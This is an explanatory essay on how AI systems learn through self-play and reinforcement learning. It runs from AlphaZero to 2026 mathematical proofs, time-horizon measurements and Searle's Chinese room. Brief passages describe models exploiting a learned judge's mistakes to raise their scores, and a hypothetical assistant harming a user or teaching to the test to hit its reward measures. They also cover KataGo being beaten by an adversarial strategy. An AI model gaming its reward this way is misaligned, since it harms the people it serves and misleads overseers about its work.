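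Self-play also worked in games other than Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaZero, a version of the Go program without the parts that relied on the symmetry of the Go board. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training, and Elmo, a champion program for the Japanese game shogi, after less than two. In 100-game matches, it beat Stockfish with 28 wins and 72 draws, and Elmo with 90 wins, 8 losses and 2 draws. Some chess experts complained that the match conditions had handicapped Stockfish, but in a 1,000-game contest that DeepMind published a year later, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six.

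The four hours are a little misleading, since 5,000 specialised chips were generating games the whole time. Programmers who later rebuilt the system for Go used 2,000 graphics processors for nine days. AlphaZero was also less general than its name suggests. Silver and colleagues used the same learning method for every game but trained a separate copy for each, so the chess copy couldn't play Go.

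### From board games to language models

A language model can't play a maths problem against itself, but it can attempt the problem many times. If it succeeds 2 percent of the time, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is

1 − 0.98^100 ≈ 0.87

or 87 percent. A verifier picks out the successes, and training reinforces them. As in AlphaGo Zero, the lesson comes from something better than the model's typical output.

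A common method scores each attempt by comparing it with the others at the same problem:

A = (r − r̄) / σ

Here r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, r̄ is the average over the group, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much the results vary. With 2 successes in 100 attempts, r̄ is 0.02 and σ is 0.14, so each correct attempt scores 7 and each wrong one −0.14. Training then makes the words in the correct attempts much more likely and the words in the wrong attempts slightly less likely.

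If each round of training doubled the model's odds of success, its first-try success rate would rise from 2 percent to 57 percent after six rounds. The model would also get better at other problems where the same habits help, such as checking a calculation before answering. A problem that it used to solve once in 10,000 attempts might then become feasible.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek presented R1-Zero, a model it had trained from an ordinary language model with 671 billion weights. According to a later update of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), all the rewards came from fixed rules, such as whether the answer matched the known one, whether the code ran correctly and whether the output had the right format. DeepSeek gave the model no worked solutions at this stage. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025)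 reports that the model's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 71.0 percent. Taking the most common answer from many attempts raised the score to 86.7 percent.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages, because the rewards didn't discourage this. DeepSeek added readable examples and further training to produce the model it released, which scored 79.8 percent according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The name "Zero" fits R1-Zero less well than it fits AlphaGo Zero, because R1-Zero was built on a model that had already learned from a vast amount of human writing, and people had supplied the problems and the answers.

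### Setting its own problems

People may not be able to keep supplying enough useful training data. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 new internet text will not appear fast enough to keep AI improving at its present pace, and they think humans may struggle to produce useful demonstrations for superhuman systems. Genewein and colleagues suggest that data from a system's own interactions, in simulations and in the real world, could make up for the shortage fairly smoothly.

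A model can also write problems for itself. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), one language model both sets and solves programming puzzles, and ordinary software that runs Python checks them. Each puzzle has a program, an input and an output. For example, if the program doubles a number and adds one, an input of 3 gives an output of 7. The model sometimes has to predict the output, sometimes find an input that would produce a given output, and sometimes write the program from only a few inputs and outputs.

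The difficulty has to be right, because a model learns nothing from a puzzle that it always solves or never solves. Zhao and colleagues therefore let the model attempt each new puzzle several times, and reward the puzzle-setter by

1 − (share of attempts that succeed)

unless the share is 0 or 1, in which case there is no reward. A puzzle that the model solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875, and one that it solves seven times in eight earns 0.125. As the model improves, old puzzles stop paying and it has to invent harder ones. AlphaGo Zero had this for free, because its opponent was always about as good as it was.

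Zhao and colleagues tried this on a coding model with 7 billion weights. Its average score on six mathematics tests rose from 23.9 to 39.1, though it had practised only on programs. Its overall average for coding and mathematics was 50.4, compared with 48.6 for the best similar model that had learned from human-written problems. Larger models gained more, with the overall average rising by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion weights and by 13.2 for one with 14 billion.

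These results are good, but the model's skill at inventing puzzles contributed less to them than one might expect. When Zhao and colleagues trained another 7-billion-weight model only to solve puzzles, and not to set better ones, it still made about four-fifths of the gain. Some models trained on human-written problems also remained ahead in mathematics, with averages of up to 45.8. Like R1-Zero, all these models had started by learning from human text.

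In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) removed even that. They started with two networks with random weights. One, the generator, writes short programs in a language that has very few instructions but can express any computation. The other, the learner, predicts the programs' output one byte at a time. The generator earns a reward when a program's output would push the learner's weights further in the direction they have recently been moving. Rewarding it for output that is hard to predict would fail, because it could produce random noise. Noise scores badly under the actual reward because the learner can't make consistent progress on it.

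Neither network trained on any real data. Yet as Cowsik and colleagues spent more computing power on self-play, the learner got better at predicting real text, images, speech and music. The errors followed a smooth curve,

L(C) = E + A · C^(−α)

where L is the error, C is the computing power, and E, A and α are constants that differ between types of data. Apart from DNA, the curves were broadly similar. Choosing programs at random worked much less well, so the self-play was doing something useful. It had evidently found patterns, perhaps such as repetition and nesting, that occur in many kinds of data.

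The system did get some information from real text and DNA, because the researchers used them to choose settings such as the learning rate. Predicting bytes slightly better is also a long way from holding a conversation. Self-play can't reveal that Lima is the capital of Peru, because that doesn't follow from anything the machine can compute, so a self-taught system still has to get such facts from outside sources.

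### New ability or better aim?

Many researchers doubt that reinforcement learning teaches language models anything new. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after such training on pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

Training can make a model much more reliable while reducing the number of problems it can solve. If the original model solves each of ten test problems 5 percent of the time, it scores 5 percent on a single attempt, but with 256 attempts at each problem it will almost certainly solve all ten. If the trained model always solves eight of them and never solves the other two, its single-attempt score rises to 80 percent, but its score for 256 attempts falls from about 100 percent to 80.

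Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion weights was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. People who read the original models' reasoning on the hardest problems usually found at least one sound solution, so the models were mostly not guessing. In one training run, the single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while the score for 256 attempts fell. By contrast, models that learned from a stronger model's written solutions became able to solve problems they couldn't solve before.

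The scoring formula is part of the reason. If every attempt at a problem fails, every reward equals the average, so all the scores are zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that a model therefore learns nothing from the hardest problems, even though it has the most to learn from them. Models commonly get eight attempts per problem, and a model that succeeds on 2 percent of its attempts will fail all eight about 85 percent of the time.

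Later work supports Yue and colleagues on short training runs. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training. The original model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. Some of the improvement may come from how the model begins its answer. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites a finding that making one model start with a cue such as "Alright" recovers much of the gain from training.

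Longer training seems to do more. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports that accuracy rose from 30.0 to 40.8 percent when training continued for 2,000 steps after progress appeared to have stopped, and describes this as a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. Cai and colleagues got models past the hardest problems by giving them a few worked solutions from a teacher, for about 20 problems in each of three rounds, before further reinforcement learning. The average score for 256 attempts rose by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. This shows that the ceiling can be raised, but the teacher's help means it isn't a clean case of self-teaching.

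The distinction between a new ability and a more reliable old one is also blurry. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training improves the small steps a model can already do, which lets it complete chains of reasoning that the original model couldn't. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the proof about once in a million attempts, so the proof is out of reach in practice, and 256 attempts would almost certainly all fail. If training on easier problems makes each step 95 percent reliable, the model will complete the proof 36 percent of the time.

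AlphaGo Zero is an extreme case of this. Its random starting network could in principle have played a perfect game by luck, so one could say that self-play only made existing moves more likely. Yue and colleagues accept that even random text would contain the right answer after astronomically many attempts, so they compare models over a realistic number. By that standard, AlphaGo Zero clearly acquired new abilities, while the language models they tested in 2025 mostly didn't. Their experiments covered only short training on fixed sets of problems, with models of modest size, so they don't show that a language model can't go further. Yue and colleagues suggest more training, better exploration and longer interaction with an environment. By late 2026, AI systems were solving research problems that no human had solved, including one about the Navier–Stokes equations that Genewein and colleagues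 mention, so the systems were not limited to what their human examples contained.

### Training on one's own output

A model that trains on its own unchecked output tends to get worse. Suppose a phrase appears in one of every 1,000 passages of human text, and each new model learns from 1,000 passages written by the previous one. Even if every model reproduces the frequencies in its data exactly, the phrase has a 37 percent chance of being missing from the first batch, and once it is gone it can't come back. After ten generations, the chance that it has disappeared is about 84 percent. Rare words, unusual facts and minority opinions disappear first, and errors build up as each model copies those of the last.

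Researchers call this model collapse. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that after nine generations of such training, a language model continued a passage about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

In these experiments, each generation's output replaced the data before it. Other researchers found that the collapse doesn't happen if the new text is added to the original human data, so the phrase in the example would never vanish. A verifier helps in a different way, by adding information that the model didn't have. A model that keeps only its correct proofs learns from better work than it usually produces. But a verifier that checks only for correctness doesn't preserve variety, and a loss of variety is partly why the trained models in Yue and colleagues' tests solved fewer problems over many attempts.

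### An opponent with the same blind spot

Self-play can also leave a program with weaknesses that its copies never exploit. KataGo is a superhuman Go program that learned mainly by self-play. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program purely to beat it. Ordinary amateurs could defeat their program, but it eventually won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo. It led KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring. KataGo misjudged the danger until it was too late to escape.

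People could copy the trick. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned it from the program's games and beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help. A human expert would have seen the threat easily. KataGo's usual opponents were copies of itself that misjudged rings in the same way, so it had rarely lost because of the mistake.

To keep AlphaGo Zero from forming narrow habits, its training added random noise to the move probabilities so that the search might try any move. Even so, the program was surprisingly late to learn ladders, the long zigzag captures that human beginners learn in their first lessons. A program can be far better than people on average and still be worse in particular positions.

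The obvious remedy is to train against a wider range of opponents, including ones built to find weaknesses. KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training, which made the original trick much less effective, but researchers then trained new attackers that beat the improved versions. This is a serious problem for anyone who must rely on such a system while others are trying to defeat it. KataGo's skill is still superhuman, since a professional who didn't know the trick would still lose to it.

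### When there is no verifier

No set of rules can determine whether an essay is wise, a company's strategy is sound or a patient has had good advice. A second neural network, trained to predict people's ratings, can score the model's answers instead. But the model can then earn a high score by exploiting that network's mistakes, such as a preference for long answers, and it will find more of them the longer it trains.

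*SPADE* (2026) describes earlier attempts to do without outside judges. In some, a language model grades its own answers, and in others it answers a question many times and treats the most common answer as correct. Voting of this kind can work because the most common answer is often better than a typical one, as R1-Zero's jump from 71.0 to 86.7 percent shows. But voting makes a model more consistent, which is an improvement only where the model is already mostly right. If a model is right 60 percent of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise, the majority of 101 independent attempts will be right about 98 percent of the time. If it is right only 40 percent of the time, the majority will be wrong about 98 percent of the time, and training will teach it the error.

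Researchers are still looking for something better. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to a model that sets problems and one that solves them, and *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) is subtitled "Scaling without a Verifier". The judge in such a system still has to come from somewhere. It can be useful if recognising a good answer is easier than producing one, as it is for a sudoku, but recognising a good ten-year economic forecast may be as hard as making one.

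David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, proposed a different solution in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They want machines to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions, over months or years, instead of from human text or human opinions of their answers. The rewards would come from measurements of the world. A health assistant might learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, a tutor from exam results, and a system for climate research from carbon dioxide levels. People would still choose the goals, and could change the measurements if they disliked the results. Silver and Sutton expect such machines to discover ways of reasoning that don't resemble human thought, just as AlphaZero discovered new ways to play chess.

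This would use real-world measurements in place of the rules of Go, but measurements are a less reliable guide than the rules of a game. An assistant could lower someone's resting heart rate with a drug that harms them, and a tutor can raise exam results by teaching only what is on the exam.

Real-world trials are also slow. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days, or about 19 every second. A year-long exercise plan takes a year to assess, so an assistant would need 4.9 million volunteers to try that many plans in a year. In fields like this, a machine would have to learn far more from each attempt than AlphaGo Zero did, or practise in a simulation accurate enough for the lessons to hold in the real world.

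## How far have self-taught skills spread beyond games?

The rules of Go gave AlphaGo Zero an automatic way to check its results, and mathematics comes closer than almost any other field to having the same. In the programming language Lean, mathematicians can write a proof in steps small enough for a computer to confirm that each follows from what came before. Anyone can then check the proof without trusting the person or machine that wrote it. In 2026 AI systems solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, with varying amounts of human help.

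### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations apply Newton's second law to fluids, and engineers use them to design aircraft. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems and offered $1 million for the answer.

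In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that a fluid's speed can grow without limit. The fluid starts at rest, a smooth outside force acts on it, and a vortex forms that spirals inwards, getting longer and thinner as it speeds up. The proof was difficult because several terms in the equations have to become enormous yet cancel almost exactly. Otherwise the outside force would also have to become infinite, which would make the result trivial.

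OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how about 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model found the proof in 88 hours. GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to translate it into Lean and check it. The agents working on this problem wrote about 130 billion tokens, which would take a person more than 2,000 years to read at eight hours a day. OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

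People chose the problem and managed the search. OpenAI's staff assigned some groups of agents to prove that flows stay smooth and others to prove the opposite. Meanwhile, nearly 100 agents solved a similar problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in about 50 hours. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. Later, the staff used a coding tool to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others, including the group that found the proof. OpenAI says the agents produced the mathematics, although they could consult a stored copy of the internet, including what people had written about fluids.

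People may also have supplied a hint. OpenAI began work after hearing rumours, which it later traced to the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had solved a version of the Euler problem. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took on the proof after learning that the two had used a specific method on a related problem. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release, but that it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models. The dispute affects who deserves credit and how independent the agents were, but not whether the proof is correct.

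### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced on November 20 that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. The hypothesis concerns how far the number of primes below a given value can differ from a standard estimate. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that the estimate is wrong by at most about 1.1 million. The actual error is only about 38,000, but checking particular cases cannot prove that the limit holds for all numbers.

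Here a person did much more of the thinking. Alpöge had been interested in the problem since he was a student. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he began with an easier setting, then steered the search towards one where he might be able to combine two ideas. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion in the later part of the argument. The proof shows that a model can contribute to mathematics at the highest level, but not that it could have produced this proof alone.

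Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper to explain them. It would fill more than 250,000 pages, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Yet within a day, the maintainers of Lean and its main library had checked the code and announced "full confidence" in the proof, in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026).

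### A search that needed an old idea

An elliptic curve is an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. One solution is x = 3, y = 5, because 25 = 27 − 2. The tangent to the curve at this point meets the curve again where x = 129/100, which gives another solution in fractions, and repeating this step gives as many more as you like. The rank of a curve is the number of independent solutions needed to produce all the others this way, apart from a limited number of exceptions. This curve has rank 1. Nobody knows whether ranks can be arbitrarily large.

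Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record for the rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32. Quanta Magazine reported the contest in November in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits*. The searchers had an excellent verifier, because a computer can easily check a candidate curve, but they still depended on a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies had pioneered in 2006. The new curves also didn't settle whether rank has an upper limit. A good verifier evidently doesn't guarantee a new idea, although the Navier–Stokes proof shows that machines aren't always confined to existing methods.

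Many of the most striking results outside pure mathematics could also be checked independently. Genewein and colleagues mention a system that found, confirmed and drafted patches for nearly a thousand flaws in Linux that could give an ordinary user full control of a computer. A working attack proves that such a flaw is real. They also mention the conversion of Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. Jarred Sumner, the engineer who supervised that project, could compare the new program with the original.

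### Games without instructions

All these systems worked in fields that their training data covers extensively. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, is meant to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar tasks. Each task is a small turn-based game on a coloured grid, with no instructions and no stated goal. The player has to try actions, see what changes, work out what counts as winning and then plan how to win. The games require no language or knowledge of the world. The scoring compares the number of actions the player takes with the number people need, so a system that finds the answer by chance after thousands of attempts scores badly.

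When the foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading AI models scored under 1 percent. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who quoted these results, also reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 percent on the standard setup.

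The people who adapted the setup deserve part of the credit for the perfect score, since the same model scored almost 30 points lower without it. Developers had also known about the test for eight months and could train models on games of the same type, so the rise doesn't show that a model could master any unfamiliar kind of task as quickly. But the foundation keeps most of the games secret, so models can't have memorised the solutions to those games. ARC-AGI-3 resembles the constantly renewed tests that Landgrebe and Smith expected machines to fail, so this result counts against their prediction.

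### How long a task can an AI complete?

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tests something closer to paid work. It hires skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent and fits a curve of the form

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

with these symbols:

- P is the agent's chance of completing a task.
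- t is the time that the task takes a person.
- β controls how quickly the chance falls as tasks get longer.
- h is the agent's time horizon, the length of task at which its chance is exactly one half.

If β is 1, an agent with a 40-hour horizon will complete 80 percent of ten-hour tasks and about 98 percent of one-hour tasks. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

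METR published new measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks they can complete is doubling every 3.6 months. That is tenfold growth in a year, compared with a little over threefold a year between 2019 and 2025, when the length doubled about every seven months.

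The speed surprised even specialists. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) recalls guessing in January that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding about 40 hours. By March, she thought that forecast was much too cautious. Superforecasters, people with a proven record of good predictions, had done worse. Williams notes that in 2022 a group of them gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it won one in July 2025.

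The length of the horizon is much less certain than its growth. People rarely have time to attempt very long tasks, and in January METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. Claude Opus 4.6, released soon afterwards, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours. The November update added longer tasks, but their human times are also estimates.

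Independent analysts have found other problems. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked the figures in several ways and found that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks to show that equal multiples of human time don't correspond to equal increases in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, because tasks in the shorter range were all about equally hard for AI. A steady exponential trend in time horizons could therefore hide progress that was speeding up or slowing down.

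The largest discrepancy appears when companies measure their own work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares METR-style estimates with records of how AI agents performed for researchers at OpenAI and Google. An extrapolation put the length of tasks that agents complete 80 percent of the time at 26.7 hours. The figure was about 12 minutes in OpenAI's records, which is 133 times shorter, and about 9 minutes in Google's.

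Part of this gap comes from the extrapolation, since Naam's 26.7-hour figure was converted from another index, not measured by METR. An agent may also fail at a real request because it was vague or impossible. But METR itself says its tasks are much cleaner than most jobs. They come with complete instructions and a program that marks the result, and the human times are closer to a new contractor's than to those of an employee who already knows the project, so a one-week horizon doesn't mean a company can hand an agent a week of an employee's work.

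### Can the scores be trusted?

Landgrebe and Smith think that scores on tests like these are weak evidence of ability. Their main example is SWE-bench, a collection of real faults in open-source software, each with tests that check whether a model has fixed it. Developers reported scores of nearly 80 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a subset that people had vetted. In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting these scores. Its staff had audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4 percent).

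Some of these flaws made the models look worse than they were, because the tests rejected correct solutions. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems, so if no correct solution could pass those 82, a perfect programmer would score only about 84 percent. Another flaw makes models look better than they are. OpenAI found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory, evidently because the problems and solutions were on the public internet and had ended up in the training data.

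Leaks also affect tests of knowledge. Landgrebe and Smith cite an experiment in which researchers hid one of the wrong answers to a multiple-choice question, and some commercial models could supply it when asked. Nobody can work out from a question which wrong answers the examiner invented, so these models had probably seen the test. Other researchers reviewed 55 studies and concluded that no method of detecting leaks is consistently reliable.

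Companies can also raise a score by choosing what to report. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. If ten versions are equally good but luck typically moves each rating by about 10 points, the highest of the ten ratings will be about 15 points too high on average.

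Landgrebe and Smith relate these cases to Goodhart's law, which in its popular form holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. For example, a programming test may indicate programming skill until developers train models to pass it.

In March 2026, researchers at METR asked software maintainers whether they would accept fixes that recent AI agents had written and that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. According to METR's *Notes*, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half. A fix can pass every test and still be clumsy or break a project's conventions, because the tests cover only part of what maintainers want. The rejected fixes weren't memorised or fraudulent.

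### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025 Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tried to avoid leaked answers altogether in *The Illusion of Thinking* by giving language models puzzles whose difficulty they could raise one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another using a third, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three discs and 1,023 for ten.

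Shojaee and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but the accuracy of both fell to zero on harder ones. As the puzzles approached that point, the reasoning models wrote less, even though they had room to write more. Giving them the method for solving the puzzle hardly helped. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that such models have no general ability to reason that carries over to harder problems.

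Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. He pointed out that another of the puzzles, getting pairs of people across a river, has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Apple had marked the models wrong for failing to find one. Lawsen also noted that Apple required a written list of every move, which for large towers is longer than a model can output. When he asked several models for a short program that prints the moves for 15 discs, they wrote it correctly.

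The limit on length can't explain all of the models' failures. A list of moves for ten discs takes perhaps 10,000 tokens, well within what the models could write. Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) and found that models still had trouble at about eight discs. But the models solved the river puzzle with more than 100 pairs when they were given versions that have a solution.

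A simpler explanation is that small chances of error add up. A model that gets each move right 99.9 percent of the time has only a 36 percent chance of completing 1,023 moves in a row. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues dealt with this by breaking the puzzle into single moves. They gave a small model the method, asked it for each move several times, and took the answer that won the vote. The model solved the puzzle with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. Apple had found a weakness in carrying out long routines, one that people share, but it hadn't shown that the models can't reason.

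### A test with no answer key

These objections don't account for the new theorems. No model can have memorised a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because there wasn't one in its training data. Goodhart's law also has little force here, because anything a proof checker accepts is a proof, which is what mathematicians want, whereas passing a software test is only a sign of good software. The main remaining loophole is that the statement in Lean might not match the problem people care about, but experts can check that by reading the statement and its definitions, without reading the proof.

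Landgrebe and Smith could fairly reply that their argument is about open, changing worlds, while mathematics is a closed one with fixed rules. But they would then be conceding that a machine can make original discoveries of a kind that until recently only a few people could make.

The theorems show what AI can do at its best, but not how often it succeeds. OpenAI started with all the open Millennium problems and announced a solution to one of them, and companies don't usually announce failed attempts. A system can also prove a great theorem and still be bad at accounting. Ordinary benchmarks are supposed to reveal this unevenness, but they are the tests most exposed to leaks and Goodhart's law. Sceptics therefore have a weak case for dismissing AI's greatest successes, but a stronger one for doubting that a high average score means general competence.

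### How much did the machines teach themselves?

Nobody has measured how much of this skill came from human text and how much from the models' own practice. All the leading language models start by learning from human writing, so none is self-taught in the way AlphaGo Zero was. The best available evidence is a change in how fast models improve. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) compared models trained to reason with those that weren't, on four measures of ability. On three of them, reasoning models began with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the other models.

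Reinforcement learning from checkable answers is the obvious explanation, but developers made other changes at about the same time, notably letting models use much more computing power on each answer. Epoch AI could not separate these effects.

The Navier–Stokes agents also learned from their own work during the search. A machine discovered the Euler solution, and other machines built on it within days. Partway through, staff replaced the model with a further-trained version, but much of what the agents had learned was in their messages to each other, not in their weights. They learned from these messages much as mathematicians learn from each other's papers.

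### Work that no program can mark

Epoch AI found faster progress on three of four measures. Those three mostly cover mathematics and programming, where software can check the answers. The fourth, WeirdML, tests unusual machine-learning problems and showed no acceleration. Software can check its answers too, but WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers haven't concentrated on that setup in training. With only about a year of earlier data, the comparison is weak, but it suggests that having software to check answers isn't enough, and that the gains go mainly to the kinds of task on which developers train their models.

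METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The second result is more informative because it includes a human comparison. The first shows only that the models fall short of METR's staff, since most people couldn't design an evaluation that METR would use either.

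Professionals have judged AI more favourably when the task is self-contained. In September 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, a test in which experienced workers from 44 occupations compare a model's work with a colleague's without knowing which is which. The judges rated the best model's work at least as good as the colleague's in just under half of cases. By December, OpenAI reported about 71 percent for its newest model. The tasks included legal briefs and nursing plans, which no program can mark as right or wrong, so models can evidently improve a great deal without a perfect verifier.

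Those tasks came with full instructions and the necessary files, which ordinary jobs often lack. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch AI's index of general ability, met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. Missing instructions or files may be the reason, but the cause could be something else.

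These results can't show whether judgment is a permanent barrier or only a delay. METR has found that horizons in several other fields are growing exponentially at a similar rate to software's, though from very different starting points. If a field's horizon is a hundred times shorter than software's but doubles every 3.6 months, the field is about two years behind. METR's judgment tasks are too new to have a trend, so nobody yet knows whether models are improving on them, or how fast.

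## Does autonomous skill require understanding, a body or intentions?

Some philosophers would hesitate to call a machine intelligent even if it did all this work well. They think it would lack something people have, such as an understanding of its own words, a body for learning practical skills, or intentions. An objection like this may mean that the machine will fail at the task, or just that it will succeed without a mind. Only the first claim is a reason to doubt that machines can acquire superhuman skills.

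### The Chinese room

The best-known argument about understanding dates from the time when Roger Schank and others at Yale were writing programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Did he eat it? The story doesn't say, but a person would answer no, and a program like Schank's could print the same answer. Some researchers concluded that such a program literally understood the story. The philosopher John Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, tested this by imagining himself in the computer's place:

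1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, which looks to him like meaningless squiggles.
2. They give him a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first batch by their shapes alone.
3. They give him a third batch, with more rules in English, which specify the symbols he should hand back.
4. Without his knowing it, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. They call the symbols he hands back answers, and the English rules the program.
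5. He gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers at writing them, that nobody can tell his answers from those of a native speaker.
6. He still doesn't understand a word of Chinese.

In his thought experiment, Searle has everything that a program could give a computer, but the symbols mean nothing to him. He concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding, because the rules for combining symbols don't give the symbols meaning for whoever or whatever follows them.

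In the fifth step, Searle assumes that the room's answers are as good as anyone's, whereas Penrose thought that mathematicians could do something no computer could. Searle has no objection to using computers as tools for studying the mind. He also accepts that a machine could think, since he regards our brains as machines that do. In his view, an artificial brain with the same causal powers would think too, but not merely because it was running the right program.

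The most common reply to Searle's Chinese room argument is that the man is only part of a system, which also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stores of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. The only reason to believe that a second subsystem in his head understands it is that the answers are good, and whether good answers are enough to show understanding is the point in dispute. Searle adds that, by the same reasoning, his stomach might count as understanding something, because one can describe digestion as information processing.

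This isn't conclusive, because a process can go on inside someone without that person knowing what it achieves. The picture of a man with a rulebook is also misleading about scale. A language model with 100 billion weights carries out roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions for each token it produces. At one a second, without a break, the man would need more than 6,000 years to produce one token. Few people can have reliable intuitions about what a process of that size understands. Searle could reply that size is irrelevant, because more meaningless steps can't add up to meaning. Philosophers still disagree about this.

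Another reply is to put the computer in a robot with a camera and limbs, so that the symbols have some connection to the world. Searle answers that he could do the computer's job there too. Some of the Chinese symbols that reach him would now come from the camera, and some that he hands back would move the robot's limbs. He wouldn't know this, and he would understand no more than before. He also thinks that people who give this reply concede that manipulating symbols isn't enough by itself for understanding.

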